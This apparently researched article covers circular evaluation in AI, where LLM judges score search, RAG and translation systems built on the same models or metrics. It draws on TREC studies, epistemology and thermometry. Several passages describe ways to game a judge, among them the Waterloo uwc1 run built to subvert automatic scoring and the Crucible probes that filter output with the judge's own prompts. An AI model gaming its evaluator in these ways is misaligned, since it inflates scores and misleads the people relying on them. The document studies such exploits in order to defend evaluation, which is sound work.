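# Circular evaluation in AI research: when benchmarks and the models they test depend on one another

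## What makes an evaluation circular

AI developers measure progress with evaluations, in which they give a system tasks, score its output and compare the score with other systems' scores. An evaluation is circular when its result, or the case for trusting that result, depends on the system being tested or on a closely related one.

The simplest example involves search engines. BM25 is a classic method that ranks documents by how well their words match those of a query. If an evaluator defines the relevant documents for any query as the top 20 that BM25 returns, BM25 gets a perfect score for finding relevant documents. This tongue-in-cheek example comes from the University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) give a version with the top ten in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* and remark that nobody would accept such an evaluation.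 The circular evaluations that get published involve more steps, so they are harder to spot. A language model may have written the test questions, supplied the correct answers, or graded the responses, while the system being tested contains that same model or learned from its output.

### The parts of an evaluation

A benchmark is a reusable test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the task is to answer grade-school word problems. The metric, the rule that turns answers into a number, is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one.

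Exact matching doesn't work when many different answers are acceptable, as in summarization or translation. Evaluators then have to rely on opinion. A human label records a person's opinion, such as whether a document is relevant to a query or which of two answers is better. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so evaluators increasingly use a judge, a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other systems.

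A judge is a measuring instrument, and somebody has to check it. That check is a meta-evaluation. Usually the judge and a group of people score the same set of systems, and the researchers compare the two rankings that come out. A common measure of agreement is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of systems, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (D), and, if there are no ties,

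τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Five systems make ten pairs, so if the judge and the humans disagree about one pair, tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. The share of pairs in dispute is (1 − τ)/2, so Dietz and colleagues read a tau of 0.84 as disagreement about roughly 8% of pairs. Tau measures agreement only on the order of whole systems, not on individual labels. Dietz and colleagues point to dialogue metrics tested by Shikib Mehri and Maxine Eskenazi, where system rankings could correlate perfectly while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61.

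### Drawing the dependencies

A dependency graph has a node for each model, dataset, metric or judge, and an arrow from each of them to whatever people built, chose or validated with it. For the search example, an ordinary evaluation and a circular one look like this:

```
ordinary:   human assessors  →  relevance labels  →  BM25
circular:   BM25             →  relevance labels  →  BM25
```

The last arrow in each line represents the evaluation, which uses the labels to validate BM25. On the circular line, the arrows lead from BM25 back to BM25, forming a cycle.

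A shared source has a different shape. Suppose a model M grades the responses on one benchmark and wrote the answer key for another, and a new system does well on both:

```
M  →  grades on benchmark 1      →  new system
M  →  answer key of benchmark 2  →  new system
```

The dependencies here don't form a loop, because nothing about the new system went into M. But the developers will be tempted to report the two benchmarks as separate confirmations, even though both will reward any mistake that M and the new system happen to share. Two graders whose errors are independent, and who each approve a bad answer 10% of the time, will both approve it 1% of the time. If both graders take all their errors from M, the figure stays at 10%. Using judges from different companies helps less than it seems to, because they still share much of their training text, as the University of New Hampshire page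 notes.

The same evaluation can appear as a fork or a cycle, depending on how the graph groups models. If M also supplied training data for the new system, M influences both the system and its grades. This appears as a fork when every model has its own node, and as a cycle when M and its descendants share one. The shared node is better whenever the descendants inherit whatever makes the grades go wrong. Self-preference, the tendency of judges to score their own outputs above equally good outputs of others, is a reason to suspect that they often do. A program can look for either shape, even across many papers at once.

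### Four places where a loop can enter

An evaluation can become circular through its test items. A model may write the questions, or a benchmark's makers may keep only the questions that certain models get wrong. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 31.2% included items that language models had generated, and 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks. Any circularity in the reused data carries over to the new benchmark.

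BM25's perfect score came from the answer key. Having people produce the key does not always prevent this problem. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which assessors who saw a model's answer before giving their own conformed to it significantly more often, even when it was plainly wrong. The resulting labels depend on the model even though people assigned them. Even a key written entirely by people can fail if a language model can predict its contents. A search system that uses a model to predict the assessors' checklist and writes the predicted points into its answers scores well without serving users any better.

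Circularity in scoring has drawn the most attention because model judges are so convenient. In Bean and colleagues' sample, 17.1% of benchmarks used a judge for at least part of the scoring. The clearest case of circularity is a system that uses a judge to pick its own best output and is then scored by the same judge.

Only 53.4% of the reviewed articles offered any evidence that their benchmark is valid, meaning that it measures what it is named for. That evidence can itself be circular, for example when researchers trust a judge because it agrees with labels that a related model drafted. It can also go out of date, as the University of New Hampshire page describes. A meta-evaluation finds that a judge agrees with people about current systems. Developers then discover that building the judge's signal into their systems improves them, by human standards too. Soon the leaderboard is full of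 systems that share the judge's signal, and the meta-evaluation no longer applies because it covered systems of another kind, although the leaderboard shows no sign of a problem.

A study can use a language model without being circular. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to cut the candidate articles for their review from 2,189 to 522, which experts then screened by hand. They checked the model against human decisions on 50 articles. It will have wrongly excluded some articles, but the review does not set out to show that GPT-4o mini is good at anything, so using it does not make the review circular.

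### Contamination and Goodhart's law

Two better-known problems also inflate scores and are often grouped with circular evaluation. One is test-set contamination, in which a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data, so the model can recite what it should have worked out. Here the test influences the model. The answer key may be entirely correct and written entirely by humans, but it is no longer secret. New questions from the same human source will expose contamination because the model's score will drop. This check doesn't work for a circular answer key if the same model writes the new answers.

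Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. Dietz and colleagues mention industry experience with search systems tuned for a single ranking metric, which did worse on things users care about, such as whether they click on a result and stay on the page. This can happen even when no model had any part in the metric. Circularity can also occur without optimisation pressure, as in the opening example, where nobody tuned BM25 to reach its perfect score. Both problems are present when developers tune a system against a judge and then report that judge's score.

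(The term "CircularEval" in MMBench, a benchmark for models that handle images, means asking a multiple-choice question several times with the answer options rotated, and is unrelated.)

### Why self-support proves little

Philosophers have studied the basic form of this problem under the name "bootstrapping" since 2000, when Jonathan Vogel introduced the example of a driver called Roxanne. Her fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to think so and no other way of knowing how much fuel is in the tank. In the version given in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013), the gauge reads full on day one, so Roxanne believes that the tank is full and infers that the gauge was right. On day two it reads a quarter, so she believes that the tank is a quarter full and again infers that the gauge was right. After ten days of this, she believes the gauge has been right every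 time and concludes that it is reliable.

Vogel used the story against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, because each of Roxanne's steps seems acceptable under that theory. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that many other theories have the same problem. Any of them will count Roxanne's conclusion as justified if it allows a source to justify beliefs before one has justification for thinking the source reliable.

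Nearly everyone agrees that she has learned nothing about the gauge, but they still disagree about why. Barnett holds that she shouldn't have trusted an unchecked gauge about the fuel in the first place, so trusting it about its own accuracy is only a special case of that mistake. Others think she may believe the reading and that the mistake comes in a later step.

Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* offers the diagnosis that carries over best to AI evaluation. It starts from the old idea that an investigation that cannot undermine a claim cannot support it either. Titelbaum calls Roxanne's procedure a no-lose investigation. She begins without justification for believing that the gauge works, but she knows in advance that nothing she observes will count against it and that, if it does work, she will end up with justification for saying so. Titelbaum compares her to a king who wants to know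 whether his jester is really a ladies' man, and who orders the jester to tell tales of his conquests, inventing convincing ones if he has none. The king will hear convincing tales either way, so they are no evidence that the jester is a ladies' man.

We can express the same point with probabilities, which allow for degrees. Suppose a good system passes an evaluation with probability *a* and a bad one with probability *b*. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the system is good by *a*/*b*. Roxanne's gauge agrees with itself whether or not it is reliable, so *a* and *b* are both 1 and the odds don't change. Few AI evaluations are this uninformative. A test that passes 95% of good systems and 5% of bad ones multiplies the odds by 19. If circularity raises the pass rate of bad systems to 90%, the factor falls to about 1.06, though a pass looks the same in both cases.

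### The reply from thermometry

Forbidding all self-support would go too far. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, following William Alston, explains that there is no way to show that sense perception is reliable without relying on perception at some point. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that a blanket ban is unwarranted and that fairly modest restrictions would be enough. The philosopher Hasok Chang's account of the history of the thermometer, in a 2004 book, suggests what a workable restriction might be.

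Testing early thermometers was circular. To know whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, one had to measure the temperature by some other means, and the only other means was another thermometer with the same problem. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, reports that thermometers with different liquids agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagreed in between. When mercury read 50 degrees, alcohol read 44 and water 26.

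In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault gave up on proving any thermometer right and set a weaker requirement, that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. He varied the glass in mercury thermometers and the density of the air in air thermometers. When the air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of crystal read 360.5 and one made with ordinary glass read 354. Granados Mateo reports in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the air thermometers stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. The test eliminated mercury, a serious rival to air, and air could have failed in the same way, but passing did not show that air thermometers give the true temperature.

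Regnault's own apparatus was partly circular. His air thermometer included a mercury thermometer, the type he was discrediting, to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this by arguing that the tubes held so little air that an error there could barely change the final reading, and that Regnault was testing whether the final readings agreed, however he obtained them. The dependency did not spoil the experiment because it was small and its size was known.

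Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration. Researchers start from a standard that they cannot yet justify, use it to build a better one, and then correct the first against the second. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, puts more weight on agreement between methods with different assumptions. Jean Perrin obtained Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of substance, from the jitter of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan obtained much the same value from the charge of the electron, in an experiment where that jitter was only noise. A shared mistake could hardly have produced this match. As with the shared-source problem, agreement is weaker evidence the more the methods' assumptions overlap.

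It is doubtful how much of this reassurance applies to AI. First, Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, accepts that such circles need not be vicious but finds them harder to escape in psychology, where researchers often lack a shared external observation. "Reasoning" and "harmlessness" in a language model seem closer to that situation than to temperature. Second, air expands the same way regardless of how thermometers are designed, but AI developers change their systems to score well with an evaluator. According to the University of New Hampshire page, whatever they can put into the evaluator they can also put into the system. Iteration therefore needs a continuing supply of evidence that the models and metrics under test did not shape, such as fresh human judgments or a physical outcome.

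### The test

Unlike Roxanne's ten days, Regnault's experiment could have come out badly. Any evaluation can be judged the same way, by asking whether it could have exposed the failure it is meant to exclude.

Whether an evaluation is circular depends on which failure it is meant to detect. An answer key made of BM25's own results can never show that BM25 misses relevant documents. But those results are the right key for testing whether a faster rewrite of BM25 still returns the same documents, and Dietz and colleagues allow for this kind of use.

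Some well-regarded evaluations are also partly circular. In the shared tasks of TREC, a long-running evaluation series for search systems, human assessors cannot read every document, so the organisers pool the top results of the participating systems and have people judge only those. The systems therefore help choose the documents used to test them. Assessors can still mark a system's top results as irrelevant, so the evaluation can detect a system that performs badly. But if every system in the pool misses a relevant document, no one judges it, and a newer system that finds it may get no credit.

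## Search systems scored by the model that reranks them

Most modern search engines work in stages. A fast method such as BM25 fetches a hundred or a thousand candidate passages, and then a slower, more accurate model called a reranker compares each one with the query and moves the best to the top. A judge that grades passages for an evaluation does nearly the same job, since it also predicts how relevant a passage is to a query. Developers can therefore use the judge as the reranker, in which case the same model both ranks the passages and grades them.

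### Relevance labels and NDCG

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run TREC since 1991. Its assessors read each pooled passage and give it a grade, called a relevance judgment or label. A passage gets 0 if it is unrelated to the query, 1 if it is related but contains no part of an answer, 2 if it contains an answer that may be unclear or buried, and 3 if it is devoted to the query and answers it. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, estimates that six contractors need two to four weeks to judge a typical track, which is TREC's name for a task.

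The usual score built on these labels is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). It adds up the grades of the passages that a system returned, counting each one for less the further down the list it appears, and divides the total by what the best possible order would have earned. If g₁ is the grade of the first passage, g₂ that of the second and so on, a common version is

DCG = g₁/log₂2 + g₂/log₂3 + g₃/log₂4 + …

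NDCG = DCG / (DCG of the ideal order)

Suppose a system returns passages A, B and C, in that order, and the assessors grade them 2, 0 and 3. Its DCG is 2 + 0 + 1.5, or 3.5. The ideal order is C, A, B, which earns 3 + 1.26 + 0, or 4.26, so the NDCG is 0.82. Researchers usually count only the first 10 or 20 passages and average over many queries. A system that finds all the relevant passages and already has the grades can easily get a perfect 1 by sorting the passages from the highest grade to the lowest.

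### The case for replacing the assessors

In 2024 TREC ran a track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for passages and a language model writes an answer from them. For the search part, the organisers tried out a judge called UMBRELA, an open-source copy of a method that Microsoft researchers described in *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023). UMBRELA sends OpenAI's GPT-4o a query, a passage and the four grade definitions, with instructions to consider what the searcher wants, how well the passage matches it and how trustworthy the passage is, and then to output one grade.

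Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared UMBRELA with NIST's assessors on 77 runs from 19 teams, where a run is one system's ranked lists for all the queries. The organisers had collected the 301 queries from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline, so GPT-4o is very unlikely to have seen labels for them in training. Assessors labelled 27 of the queries without seeing UMBRELA's grades. Ranking the runs by NDCG with each set of labels gave two leaderboards with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA could replace manual labels for comparing runs. They also tried two hybrid procedures, in which assessors either skipped the passages that UMBRELA had graded 0 or corrected its grades, and saw no obvious benefit from the extra human work.

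Agreement was much weaker on single queries, where tau averaged 0.55, than on whole leaderboards. UMBRELA was also more lenient than the assessors. It gave the top grade to 384 passages that they had graded 2, and the two agreed on the top grade for only 263. Some disagreements came from assessors' mistakes. For the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", an assessor gave full marks to a document about people of Eastern European heritage. Upadhyay and colleagues had no budget for a second assessor, so nobody knows how much two people would have disagreed.

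A leaderboard can rank systems accurately even when many labels are wrong, because errors unrelated to which system found a passage tend to cancel out over many queries. Adding queries doesn't remove the bias from errors that favour particular systems. The case for replacing human assessors with UMBRELA therefore depends on whether its errors favour some systems over others, now and as the systems change.

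Guglielmo Faggioli and colleagues had already obtained a high correlation, a tau of 0.86, with GPT-3.5 on an older TREC track. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), they still warned against giving up human assessment, partly because models would end up evaluating other models.

### Reranking every system with the judge

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalyzed the same TREC data. They first pointed out that including bad systems raises a judge's measured agreement with human assessors, because any judge can tell a bad system from a decent one. Without the bottom 15 of the 75 systems in their analysis, tau was about 0.84. Among the top 20 it was only 0.51, so UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed about the order of roughly a quarter of the pairs. Researchers who want to show that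 they have beaten the state of the art care most about that part of the leaderboard.

They then simulated what would have happened if every team had used UMBRELA as its reranker:

1. Take the passages that each run returned, in their original order.
2. Sort them by UMBRELA's grades, leaving tied passages in their original order. The grades are the ones that the organisers had already produced for scoring.
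3. Score the new lists twice, once with the assessors' labels and once with UMBRELA's.
4. Compare the two leaderboards.

Suppose UMBRELA grades passages A, B and C from the earlier example as 1, 2 and 3. Reranking puts them in the order C, B, A, which raises NDCG from 0.79 to 1 by UMBRELA's labels. By the assessors' labels, NDCG rises from 0.82 to 0.94. It rises because C, the best passage, is now first, but it stays below 1 because B, which is useless, now ranks above A. Reranking has improved the list, but by less than UMBRELA's labels suggest.

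The real data showed the same pattern. Reranking consistently raised scores under the human labels, but it also made the two leaderboards disagree more:

| Systems compared | Tau, as submitted | Tau, after reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

Twelve systems now had an NDCG above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels, which is close to perfect. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with the assessors' labels. UMBRELA's leniency explains some of this gap but probably not most of it. Before the reranking, a system that scored 0.81 with UMBRELA's labels and 0.63 with the assessors' was already an outlier.

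The most striking number, the negative tau, is also the least reliable. With five systems, −0.40 means that the leaderboards disagreed about seven of the ten pairs. The human scores behind it come from 27 queries and have no error bars, and the best systems scored very close together. Reranking also made the systems more alike, since they all sorted their passages by the same grades, and similar systems are harder for any judge to rank. The drop in tau from 0.84 to 0.63 may therefore not be entirely due to circularity. A useful control would be to rerank every run with an unrelated model and see how far tau falls, but Clarke and Dietz don't report one.

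The simulation is also close to a worst case, because it used the same labels for sorting and scoring. A reranked run could lose points with UMBRELA only by failing to find relevant passages. A real team would have to get its own grades from GPT-4o, and these would differ somewhat from the ones used for scoring.

### Two runs from Waterloo

The WaterlooClarke team designed uwc1, one of the runs it submitted to the track, to subvert the automatic evaluation. The team pooled the top 20 passages from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them with a different prompt from UMBRELA's, and then had the model compare the best ones in pairs. The run ranked 5th under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the assessors' labels.

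For the second, uwc2, the team reranked the organisers' baseline run with another published judging prompt. This moved the baseline from 9th place to 4th in the assessors' ranking and from 7th to 3rd in UMBRELA's, so in this case UMBRELA's scores correctly reflected an improvement.

Developers who care about users should therefore try putting a judge in the search engine. But the judge's scores then can't distinguish a uwc1 from a uwc2, since both score high. To find out which one they have built, the developers need labels from another source.

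### The answer key as a ceiling

Soboroff, who also co-wrote the UMBRELA study, had reached a related conclusion without any experiment. A metric such as NDCG is highest when a system ranks passages exactly as the answer key does, so no system can score higher than the key itself. If a system finds a relevant passage that the key wrongly marks as irrelevant, ranking that passage first lowers its score. When a language model wrote the key, a system built on a better model will therefore look worse than one that copies the old model's mistakes.

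Soboroff accepts that this argument applies to human answer keys too. A second assessor, scored against the first one's labels, would also get less than full marks. He concludes that "superhuman" results on such benchmarks are measurement error. The case for human labels is that search engines exist to serve people, so human opinion is a more sensible ceiling than GPT-4o's.

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested what happens near that ceiling. They took the top 100 passages that BM25 returned for each query in two older TREC collections and reranked them with several language models. They also made "oracle" rankings by sorting the passages according to the human labels, sometimes with deliberate errors added. Versions of Google's Gemini then acted as judges, with a prompt based on UMBRELA's. These are some of the NDCG scores for the 2019 collection:

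| How the passages were ordered | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a trained reranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as reranker | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Oracle, sorted by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |

According to the human labels, the oracle is far ahead of both rerankers. According to Gemini, it is behind them.

The oracle's win in the human column is circular, because the same human labels were used to sort the passages and to score them. The UMBRELA simulation had the same circularity, with labels from a model instead of people. We can't tell from the table alone whose ordering was better, and Balog and colleagues take the human labels as the truth. Comparing the oracles with one another is more informative. When Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked only the oracle lists, which had varying numbers of errors, its tau with the human order was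 0.60 on one collection and 0.87 on the other. With BM25 and the language-model rerankers included, tau fell to 0.08 and 0.14. The judge could distinguish better from worse rankings reasonably well until it had to compare them with rankings made by other models.

Writing style doesn't seem to explain the preference. The researchers found that Gemini 1.5 Pro graded 4,000 passages no higher after Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote them. RankT5 also benefits, even though it is built on T5, an older Google model, rather than on Gemini. A likely explanation is that these models have learned similar ideas of what counts as relevant, which differ from the assessors'.

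### How much a system gains from knowing the judge

RAG systems write answers as well as rank passages. Evaluators often grade these answers with "nuggets", single facts that a good answer should contain, each written as a question with its correct answers. Nuggets written by people seem like a good defence against circularity, because people decide which facts matter and the judge only checks whether the answer contains them.

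In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this defence with subversion probes, which are wrappers around an existing system that change its output to exploit a suspected weakness in the judge. If the judge's score rises and human ratings don't, the weakness is real. The reranking simulation was an early example of such a probe. The team built a RAG system called Crucible, which generates its own nuggets from the documents it finds, extracts sentences that answer them and assembles the sentences into a report with citations. The judge was AutoARGUE, which uses Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to look for the official nuggets in each sentence and to check that the cited document supports the sentence.

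The test data came from a TREC task with 19 report requests and ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. Assessors had written 10 to 20 nuggets for most requests without help from a language model. One group of probes used AutoARGUE's own prompts to remove sentences that the judge would have marked down. Another replaced Crucible's nuggets with the official ones, to simulate a system that guesses every nugget.

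| What Crucible was given | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citation prompt | Citations that support their sentence | up 18–20% |
| Nugget-matching prompt | Nuggets per sentence | up 11–140% |
| Nugget-matching prompt | Sentences containing a nugget | up 3–7% |
| Official nuggets | Share of nuggets covered | up 44–59% |
| Official nuggets and both prompts | All four measures | scores of 0.97–0.99 |

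The percentages are relative to unmodified Crucible, and the ranges cover reports of different lengths. Filtering out sentences also usually lowered the share of nuggets covered.

Near-perfect scores are expected from a leaked answer key, and human graders would give them too. The result is worrying because systems may be able to guess parts of the key without a leak. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible came up with the assessors' question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson, although the team hadn't tuned it to imitate the assessors' nuggets. A real system would guess only some of the nuggets, so the last two rows of the table are upper limits.

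There is little evidence on whether the reports got better for readers. The team compared two reports on one request and couldn't agree which had more relevant facts, though one member found the filtered report's citations more trustworthy. Later, in one TREC 2025 track, filtering with AutoARGUE's citation prompt raised the citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and the team's approaches all ended up between 0.97 and 0.99. In another track, people checked the citations by hand and gave the methods scores from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they varied much more between methods when people checked the citations than when AutoARGUE did.

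### What happens as systems adopt the judge

*LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) uses these results to make a prediction about the whole field. When developers adopt a judge that passed its meta-evaluation, they make that meta-evaluation out of date. Dietz calls this process, described earlier, the co-adaptation spiral, and it can happen without anyone cheating.

There is evidence for most of the steps. UMBRELA passed its meta-evaluation on a track where few systems contained a judge. Reranking with it improved results as judged by humans, and the simulation shows how widespread adoption could affect the leaderboard. Adoption also seems to be under way. The title of *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) lists "ensemble judging" as part of a competing system. Evaluators still validate judges on old systems for use on new ones. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that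 Help Readers* (2026) provides an automatic judge that was checked against human rankings of submitted runs and is meant to score future systems without further work by assessors.

The last step of the spiral, in which companies deploy worse systems because a judge model scored them higher, is still a conjecture, and Dietz gives no example of it. It would be hard to detect without the human evaluation that the judge was meant to replace.

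### Whether the safeguards work

An obvious precaution is to keep the judging model out of every system under test. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tests this by turning eight rerankers from three families into judges and having each one score all eight, along with plain BM25. As judges, the rerankers matched or beat UMBRELA in roughly 40% to 50% of comparisons with human labels. They also tended to rank themselves first and other rerankers from their own family next.

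Judges from a different family weren't neutral either. Those from the monoT5 and RankLLaMA families rated each other's rerankers second best and rated the third family, Rank1, much lower, sometimes close to BM25. The low ratings may be partly fair, since human labels also put Rank1 behind the other two. But the human labels may themselves be unfair to Rank1, because assessors had never seen up to 29% of the passages in its top ten. All three families were trained on MS MARCO, which may be a shared source of their errors. Using a judge from a different family removes the worst of the self-preference, but not any errors the models share.

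In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several models, excluding any model related to the system being scored. A vote can't cancel errors that the models share, and it may hide them, because unanimous agreement looks convincing. There are also few accurate judges to choose from. Teams submitted 36 sets of automatic relevance labels to the 2025 RAG track, and the best sets' agreement with assessors was only 0.30 to 0.34, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026).

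Organisers can also keep the judge's identity and prompt secret. This would have stopped the exact copying in the UMBRELA simulation, and it would make Crucible's prompt filters harder to build. It might not have stopped uwc1, which reached 5th place without using UMBRELA's prompt. Some weaknesses are common enough among LLM judges to be exploited without knowing which one is used. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that various models confidently overrate passages that don't meet the searcher's need, and that their grades can depend heavily on a passage's length and surface wording.

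*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a tool in which experts decide which facts, or nuggets, matter before they see any suggestion from a model. The model only helps with phrasing and searches the answers for those nuggets. Experts go first because people tend to go along with a suggestion. The TREC 2024 data are consistent with this. The average tau with UMBRELA on single queries was 0.72 when assessors could see and correct its grades, compared with 0.55 when they worked alone, though the two groups labelled different queries, so this is only a hint. But Crucible got its near-perfect scores on a test that already had human nuggets and used a model only for matching. The arrangement works as long as the nuggets stay secret and are hard to guess, and Dietz concedes that it is getting harder for people to write nuggets that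 a model can't anticipate.

Soboroff would allow a model to write the answer key if it has more information than the systems it grades, for instance from training on human labels for the test queries. This advantage depends on having human labels, and it disappears once developers train their systems on the same labels.

All of these measures can delay the problem, but according to Dietz, developers can eventually build ensembles, hidden labels and varied prompts into their systems too. She recommends repeating the meta-evaluation in every development cycle, with current systems and fresh human judgments, and using subversion probes to anticipate what developers will adopt next. Developers can train a model to predict assessors' judgments, but they can't build the assessors themselves into a system, and new labels can still prove the predictions wrong. Fresh human judgments therefore break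 the loop, although Soboroff's ceiling remains, now at the level of the assessors. They also bring back the expense that made model judges attractive. In 2024 the fully manual procedure covered 27 of the 301 queries, probably too few to settle the order of the top five systems.

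## Translation systems tuned and scored with the same metric

Machine translation developers have built evaluation metrics into their systems for years, and the main annual contest, run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), still pays people to rate the translations. The field therefore has unusually good evidence of how far scores can diverge from human ratings once developers tune their systems to a metric.

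### How a metric gets into a system

Older translation metrics measure how much a system's output overlaps with a reference, usually a human translation of the same text. BLEU counts shared sequences of words, and chrF counts shared sequences of characters. Both penalise a good translation if its wording differs from the reference.

COMET, from the translation company Unbabel and its academic partners, is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It takes the source text, the translation and a reference translation as input, and predicts the rating a person would give. A related metric, CometKiwi, works without a reference. Google's BLEURT and MetricX were also trained on human ratings.

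A metric that can tell good translations from bad ones is useful for building systems as well as for scoring them. For example, developers filter training data by running a metric such as CometKiwi over millions of sentence pairs and training only on the highest-scoring ones.

Another use is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, the counterpart of reranking search results. The system produces a pool of N candidate translations. No reference is available at this point, so the metric M scores each candidate h with the candidates h′ in the pool standing in as references. The system outputs the candidate with the highest average score for the source text x:

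output = the h that maximises (1/N) Σ M(x, h, h′)

The usual alternative is greedy decoding, in which the system writes a single translation by always adding the most probable next word.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term metric interference for what happens when developers use the same metric, or a related one, for tuning and for evaluation. Normally, a metric computes a quality score q from the source text, the system's output h(x) and a reference r:

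q = M(x, h(x), r)

If a metric M′ helped to shape the output, this becomes

q = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

When developers tune and score a translation system with the same metric, the score partly reflects the metric's influence on the system. Scoring with a different metric causes the same problem if its errors are correlated with those of the first. This interference is direct when developers use the metric to choose among finished translations, as in minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. It is indirect when the metric affects the model's weights, as when developers use it to filter training data. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more, and found this in their experiments.

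### Choosing translations by COMET

They had Unbabel's translation model Tower-v2-7B produce 20 candidates for each text in a WMT test set, and then chose among them with four different metrics. The effects were largest from English to Chinese:

| How the translation was chosen | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
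| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
| MBR with BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

Choosing translations by their COMET scores raised COMET by 1.16 points but lowered chrF by 3.48 and BLEU by 4.25. Earlier research comparing metric gains with human preferences implies that, with a COMET gain of this size, people would prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think that figure is probably too high here, because the translations were chosen by their COMET scores.

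The drops in chrF and BLEU are weak evidence that the translations got worse, because both metrics reward matching the reference's wording, and a translation chosen by COMET may just be a good paraphrase. Earlier studies consistently found that people preferred MBR output to greedy output, and MetricX scores improved here too, although MetricX was trained on similar data to COMET. English to Chinese is also the most extreme of the four language directions the team tested. In the other three, choosing by COMET lowered chrF by only about one point. The table is a good reason to distrust the size of the COMET gain, but it doesn't show whether the translations improved.

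Comparing individual translations gives better evidence, because the researchers had a control. They improved the system without using any metric, by replacing the 7B model with a 70B version and using greedy decoding for both. COMET and chrF then moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. When the researchers instead used COMET to choose translations, that share was about 63%, and for roughly a third of translations COMET rose while chrF fell. Translations whose chrF hadn't changed gained almost two COMET points on average.

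The distortion appeared with COMET as well as chrF when the researchers compared COMET scores with human scores from the 2024 contest. They used GPT-4 as the system free of interference and a Tower model with COMET-based MBR as the affected one. This comparison isolates the effect of interference less well, since GPT-4 and Tower differ in many other ways.

### Data filtering and model judges

For the filtering experiment, the team trained copies of Google's small Gemma-2B model on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. They chose the examples either at random or by taking the top scorers on CometKiwi, MetricX or xCOMET, a newer relative of COMET. In English-to-Chinese translation, the model filtered with a given metric scored best on that metric. But the filtered models also beat the random baseline on nearly all the metrics, including chrF and BLEU. Filtering therefore helped, but the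 interference from using the same metric to filter and score made it hard to tell which filter was best.

Even that effect mostly disappears in the other three directions, where the model trained on CometKiwi's selection came first on 26 of 27 scores, including five of the six from MetricX and all six from xCOMET. If filtering mainly taught models to exploit the metric, the models trained on MetricX's and xCOMET's selections should each have scored highest on the metric that selected their data. Differences in how well the filters work seem to matter more here than interference.

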